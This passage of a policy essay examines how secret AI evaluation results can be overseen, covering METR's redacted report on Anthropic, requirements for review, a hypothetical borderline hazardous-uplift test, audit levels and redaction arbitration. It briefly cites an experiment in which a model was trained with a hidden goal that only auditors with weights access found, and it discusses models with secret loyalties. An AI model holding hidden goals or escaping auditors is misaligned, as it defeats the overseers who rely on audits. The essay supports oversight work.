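| EU AI Act and Code | The AI Office and experts it appoints | Nearly complete model reports, and more on demand | The AI Office, prompted by its scientific panel, and the company in court |
| White House Accord | Auditors whom the companies hire | Not yet clear | Nobody has a legal right to |

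Of the bodies in the table, a congressional committee and the AI Office are best able to obtain METR's full report. The committee could subpoena it directly. The AI Office would have to show that it needed the report to judge whether Anthropic was complying with the Act. Anthropic could object that METR studied the company's research and not a model on sale. But the Code lists loss of control over AI among the risks that companies must assess, so the AI Office would have a reasonable case.

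The evidence Anthropic removed was ambiguous, by METR's own account, and MPs and congressional staff are unlikely to settle what it means just by reading it. The AI Office could appoint independent scientists to help, and a legislature could hire its own. If Anthropic is unwilling to send the Commons committee a copy of the report, it could let a scientist chosen by the committee read it at Anthropic's London office and answer members' questions in private.

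## Which arrangement suits which kind of evaluation result?

If Anthropic did let a scientist read METR's full report in London, the value of the visit would depend on what the scientist could do afterwards. A reader who is not allowed to question the evaluators, consult a colleague or tell the public that a conclusion rests on hidden evidence can do little more than endorse the report. Courts and legislatures have often given outside readers access under similar restrictions.

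### Six requirements

The judges who approved the wiretaps of Carter Page read what the FBI sent them, but nobody at the hearing had a reason to look for what was missing. A secret result therefore needs someone whose job is to argue against the official conclusion and who has read the underlying records as well as the report. That person also needs technical experts. British special advocates have almost never called a technical expert, whereas the magazine in the hydrogen bomb case had a weapons designer on its side.

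Someone without a stake in the outcome should decide what to cut from the public version. The CIA led the review of a Senate study of the agency's own detention programme, and Anthropic chose which parts of METR's evidence to remove. Even in good faith, either could have judged passages dangerous because they were embarrassing or valuable. Anyone who is overruled on a cut still needs the right to say that a conclusion rests on hidden evidence. METR had that right and used it, but the senators who read the 2002 estimate on Iraq could not quote its doubts to voters.

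People who know that something is wrong with an AI test need a safe way to say so. They are mostly the company's own testers, and the dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers, whatever its cause, may have made such people more cautious about speaking up. They may also have few options inside the company. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve safety frameworks and gave seven of them a zero for involving internal auditors.

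Finally, somebody must keep the original and set a date to review whether it should stay secret, because the reasons for secrecy expire. The FBI lost some of the files behind its wiretap applications, so nobody can check those applications now. The families of the men killed in the 1948 bomber crash waited about half a century for the accident report.

The table compares seven arrangements as they have usually worked.

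| Arrangement | Opponent who has read the evidence | Experts for the opponent | Neutral decider of cuts | Can say a conclusion rests on hidden evidence | Protected dissent | Original kept, with a review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | No | No | Yes, if the judge reads the original | In a public ruling | No | Usually kept, rarely with a date |
| Cleared counsel | Yes | Yes, if cleared | The judge | In court | Yes | Usually kept, rarely with a date |
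| Special advocate | Yes, but without full instructions | Mostly in theory | The judge | In court | Mostly | Usually kept, rarely with a date |
| Closed legislative session | Sometimes, an opposition member | Only with cleared staff | Rarely | Often only by hinting | Yes, at a political price | Depends on who holds the copy |
| Standing expert board | Only if members disagree | The board has its own | Rarely | Yes | Yes, by recorded vote | Depends on its statute |
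| Embedded evaluator | No | The evaluator has its own | No, the company decides | Yes, if the contract allows it | Weak | The company keeps it, with no date |
| Public summary | No | No | No | Only if the author admits it | No | Only if a law requires it |

None of the seven meets all six requirements. Cleared counsel comes closest, because a court has two sides and a judge, but a court acts only when somebody sues, and the model may be on sale by then. An embedded evaluator can start much earlier and usually sees more, but nobody in that arrangement has the job of disagreeing. White said, when refusing the Commons committee's request, that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. That is some reassurance about METR's accuracy, but it also means the two organisations known to have read the full evidence are on the same side. An opponent could press an argument that a balanced reviewer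 would drop, and leave someone else to judge it.

### A score just above the threshold

Suppose a company tests whether its new model helps novices with a hazardous laboratory task. Four of 40 novices (10%) succeed without the model, and 14 of another 40 (35%) succeed with it. The company's policy is to add safeguards before release if the success rate with the model reaches 30%.

Because the groups are small, the true success rate with the model could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 50% (a 95% confidence interval). The model fairly clearly helps, since the gap between the groups is 25 points and could plausibly be as small as 7 or as large as 42. It is much less clear that the model has crossed the 30% threshold. If every success rate was equally likely before the test, the probability that the true rate is above 30% is now slightly more than three in four.

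The company writes that the result is "consistent with a rate below our threshold" and releases the model without the extra safeguards. This is literally true, as was Anthropic's public statement that its research speed-up was less than twofold. A regulator accepts the report, and a group of scientists asks a court to overturn the decision. The company's files contain three facts that the report omits:

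- Two graders disagreed about five of the 14 successes. Without those five, the rate is 9 out of 40, or 22.5%.
- In a second run with better prompts, 18 of 40 novices succeeded, or 45%.
- One tester wrote a memo arguing that the company should treat the threshold as crossed.

The disputed grades favour the company and the other two facts count against it, so a fair review needs all three.

| Overseer | What it would receive | What it could catch | What the public would read |
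|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The company's report and any file the judge asks for | The range extends far above 30% | A ruling, perhaps without the figures |
| The scientists' cleared lawyer, with an expert | The records of both runs | The missing run and the disputed grades | A ruling that answers both sides |
| Special advocate | The same records, but little contact with the scientists | The missing run, but perhaps not the grading problem | An open judgment with a gist |
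| Closed legislative session | A briefing by the company, and perhaps the memo | The tester's disagreement, if the tester appears | A statement that some members are worried |
| Standing expert board | The tasks, the method and the test records | Groups that are too small, weak prompts and doubtful grading | A recommendation and the regulator's reply |
| Embedded evaluator | Whatever its access covers, including staff | The missing run and the memo, if staff speak freely | A report with the company's cuts, and a redaction statement |
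| Nobody, only a public summary | The company's own account | Perhaps the odd phrase "consistent with" | The company's own account |

The judge could spot the wide range from the report alone, but would have to guess that a second run existed to ask for it. The special advocate might miss the grading problem. The scientists may know from their own laboratories that one common mistake in this task looks like success, but an advocate who cannot ask them about grading will not learn this.

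The expert board would probably notice first that 40 people per group was too few. Narrowing the range to 30–40% would take about 350 people using the model. Few companies will run tests that large, so results close to a threshold will be common, and the policy needs a rule for them. If the company had promised in advance to treat the threshold as crossed whenever the upper end of the range exceeded it, nobody would have needed a secret file to see that the release broke the policy. METR faced similar doubt about whether Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

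A good public summary of the invented test might read as follows:

> We tested whether the model helps novices with a hazardous laboratory task. With the model, 35% succeeded, compared with 10% without it. The plausible range for the rate with the model is 22% to 50%, and our threshold is 30%. Graders disagreed about five of the 14 successes, and without those five the rate is 22.5%. In a second run with better prompts, 45% succeeded. One tester believes the model has crossed the threshold. We have withheld the task, the prompts and the answers because they could help an attacker. An outside expert has read the full records and found no other relevant run. An arbitrator will review the cuts in twelve months.

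An attacker who sees these figures learns that the model is of some use for something hazardous, which is a reason to add the safeguards before publishing. The company could also replace "45%" with "a higher rate". Both versions keep the task secret.

### Matching the arrangement to the result

A reassuring result needs the least secrecy. If only 12% of novices had succeeded with the model, most of their answers would be useless to an attacker, and the company could publish its method and an edited example of the task. Outside scientists could then look for signs that the company had not drawn out the model's full ability. An embedded evaluator could still check that the company had not left out a more alarming run.

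If 80% had succeeded, the answers would be a set of instructions, so very few people should read them. The best combination would be an expert board or embedded evaluator to confirm the facts, and one cleared critic with a technical adviser. Nobody would dispute that the model had crossed the threshold, so the critic could concentrate on the safeguards.

An opponent is most useful for a result like 35%, because two competent readers of the same file could reach opposite conclusions. The company's lawyers will argue one side well, so someone should argue the other.

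A closed session or a confidential report to a regulator is fairly safe for trade secrets, and the review date could be only a year or two away.

When a government agency runs the test and classifies it, the company is usually the excluded party. A special advocate with a cleared expert suits this case, as long as the advocate may ask the company's engineers about the method.

### What the auditing proposal adds

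*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for outside checks on AI companies. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. Its cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditors rely on | What they would probably find in the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to the model, some documents and the company's word | That the model helps, but not the second run |
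| 2 | Months, $1 million or more | Internal records, interviews and re-running some of the company's tests | The second run, if it fell within the sample |
| 3 | Years, several million dollars a year | Authority to examine anything, and continuous monitoring | All three omissions |
| 4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and several independent teams | All three, even if the company had tried to hide them |

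Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and in January 2026 they thought the top two levels were not yet feasible. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic included the interviews and internal data that level 2 calls for, but not the access to models. The levels are useful because "audited" could otherwise describe either a three-week visit or several years of monitoring. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the six companies due to hire auditors under the White House accord have also set a January date for board reviews. Their promise to hire auditors would mean more if each company named the level of audit.

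A higher level lets auditors see more, but it does not provide an outside critic. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured chances to correct facts in a draft and respond to its conclusions. Unless an outside critic had the same right, only the company would be pushing for changes to the draft.

Two of their other rules would fix problems seen in the courts. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditors should draw adverse inferences, as the trial judge did when the Air Force withheld its accident report. The auditors should also document their work well enough for another auditor with the full report to repeat the main steps, which requires someone to preserve that report.

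### Who settles a dispute over a redaction?

Evaluators can now do little about a company's redactions except comment on them. METR judged the redactions in Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report justified on balance, but Anthropic could have ignored a different judgment. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company publish a summary with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair, while the company's board and sometimes regulators receive the full report. Disagreements over redactions would go to arbitration, or to a standard-setting body once one exists. Brundage and colleagues do not say who would arbitrate or what test the arbitrator would apply.

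The mediation panel that the judge offered in the hydrogen bomb case is a workable model. For AI, the panel could include someone with experience of running such tests. It would read the original and ask what harm each passage could do, how much of it is already public, and whether a range or ratio would give readers enough information. In the invented case, the company might want to remove all mention of the second run because the prompts that produced the 45% score are valuable and dangerous. The panel could let it remove the prompts but not the score.

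Companies may ask for too many cuts if they expect an arbitrator to compromise. Final-offer arbitration, which American baseball uses for salary disputes, discourages this. Each side would submit its own redacted version, and the arbitrator would have to choose one. A company that redacted almost everything would probably lose, and so would an evaluator who insisted on printing the prompts. Choosing between whole versions is too crude a method for information that could cause deaths, so the arbitrator should first remove anything truly hazardous from both.

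A mistaken redaction is easier to reverse than a mistaken disclosure, which favours caution in doubtful cases. Judge Warren reasoned this way when he barred The Progressive from publishing its article on the hydrogen bomb. But people may use a dangerous model for months before a mistaken redaction is reversed. The evaluator should therefore be able to publish its conclusion and redaction statement immediately, while the arbitrator considers the evidence.

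Unless a law required arbitration, companies would have to agree to it by contract. An arbitrator could not release classified information, so disputes about the government's own tests need a different process.

### Checking the government's secret tests

In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, University of Virginia law professor Ashley Deeks describes two layers of secrecy in the government's own secret use of AI. Outsiders cannot see how officials make national security decisions, and the officials cannot fully see how their AI systems reach a recommendation. A classified test of a commercial model has the same two layers, because an overseer must get past the classification and then work out why the model scored as it did. Lawyers alone may struggle with this. According to the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, AI tools shift power from an agency's lawyers to its engineers.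 A Lawfare review of Deeks's book adds that government lawyers will find it hard to trace the data behind a system, especially when a contractor trained it.

Deeks proposes that Congress pass a framework law for high-risk national security AI, or at least require regular reports on it. Congress could also create a joint committee on AI with a permanent staff, which would have helped Senator Rockefeller when he had nobody to consult about the warrantless eavesdropping. Deeks suggests modeling the framework law on the covert action statute, but that statute lets a president tell only eight members of Congress. A law about AI tests should let each briefed member bring a cleared technical adviser. The Institute for Law and AI would go further and require congressional approval before the executive deploys some government AI systems. The executive would then have a reason to show its evidence,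 because Congress could otherwise refuse approval.

Deeks also expects help from unusual sources, including foreign allies and technology companies, because they hold information the government needs and can often keep a secret. A company knows its own model and could tell the NSA that a test had used the wrong version. But it may hesitate because, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out, the executive branch also buys the companies' products and licenses chip exports. The paper recommends that Congress set up an evaluator outside the executive branch, either in the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, or in a new body.

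The Foundation worries most about models secretly trained to favour a particular person or organisation. It cites an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the goal, but the team that could only question the model did not. A cleared auditor with shallow access could therefore miss a hidden loyalty.

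The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a quicker way to find cleared auditors. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would check the NSA's decisions about which models are "covered" for errors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

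These research centres could repeat a test quickly, but they are less convincing as critics because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate them, and they already work with the agencies whose tests they would assess. An evaluator that answers to Congress would be more independent but slower to set up. The centres may be most useful for repeating a sample of tests without seeing the NSA's scores, with both sets of results then sent to Congress's evaluator.

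Some of the secrecy is unnecessary. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, accepts that officials should hide details that could help an attacker, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for evaluating one. Predictable rules would also help American companies. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that five senators warned in August that unpredictable restrictions could push customers towards Chinese models.

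### Leaks and captured auditors

Companies object that every outside reader adds a risk of leaks, and evaluators are attractive targets for attackers. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them paid use of public models. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes neither group obtained anything sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses.

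The best way to limit leaks from outside review is to keep the files at the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on devices it monitors, and that different auditors see different parts of the most sensitive material. They add that the company should be unable to watch the auditors' tests, a protection that Senate staff lacked when they worked on the CIA's network. Keeping files at the company does not remove the risk of leaks, since thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two leading developers.

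Cryptography might eventually reduce the number of people who need to read the results. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company could prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, for example that 14 of 40 recorded answers had passed a fixed grading rule. The proof would not show that the rule was sensible or that the company had run no other test. A related method, which lets two parties evaluate a model without revealing their secrets to each other, has worked in trials with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems.

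Capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the body it checks, is harder to prevent. Brundage and colleagues say that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused repeated problems in other industries. They wanted progress on other ways of paying for audits by the end of 2026, but under the White House accord the companies will hire the auditors. They also propose a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the American board that has overseen company auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Several of Brundage's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain business from the plan, but inspections would also burden those organisations.

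Removing the payment would not be enough, since METR takes none and still moderates its criticism of redactions to keep its access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate institution to accredit and fund evaluators. If the institution also assigned evaluators to companies, and a law guaranteed their access, an evaluator could publish a harsh finding without losing its next job.

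### Clearances, experts and borders

If the agency under review decides who gets a clearance, it can choose its critics, or at least delay them, as the Energy Department could have done to the physicists who helped the magazine. A general clearance may not be enough either. In a podcast for Lawfare, Deeks said that a Justice Department lawyer cleared for a case about nuclear secrets would not be cleared for an unrelated counter-terrorism operation.

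One remedy is to give security clearances to a pool of lawyers and scientists before any dispute begins, so that an agency cannot pick critics to suit the case. The law could require a decision on each person's access within a fixed time and allow an appeal to someone outside the agency. It could also limit the grounds for refusal, as the nuclear safety board's statute does. Most company tests are not classified, so a confidentiality agreement would be enough for outsiders to review them.

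Even the right rules would not fix the shortage of experts, who often hold shares in AI companies. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues propose training academic researchers as part-time auditors. They would let recent company employees do narrow technical jobs on an audit but not lead it, and would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company under review.

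Assigning opponents only to borderline results would also limit the work. If six companies each release four models a year, a quarter of the results fall close to a threshold, and each dispute takes one expert a month, there would be six disputes a year, or six months of work for one person. Full audits of all six companies would take far more people, but a shortage of auditors is a weak reason to have no opponent at all.

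Overseers in other countries face all these problems and others. Export controls may stop a company from showing certain information to foreigners, and a foreign legislature may have no means of compelling it, as the Commons committee found. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments share the power to appoint and remove members of the body that inspects auditors. An ally with competent testers can also run its own test instead of asking to read an American one. If British testers repeated the hypothetical experiment with their own novices and found a success rate of 50%, the regulator would have to explain the difference, even though nobody in Britain had seen the company's files. The testers would need access to the model, which companies can still refuse in Britain.
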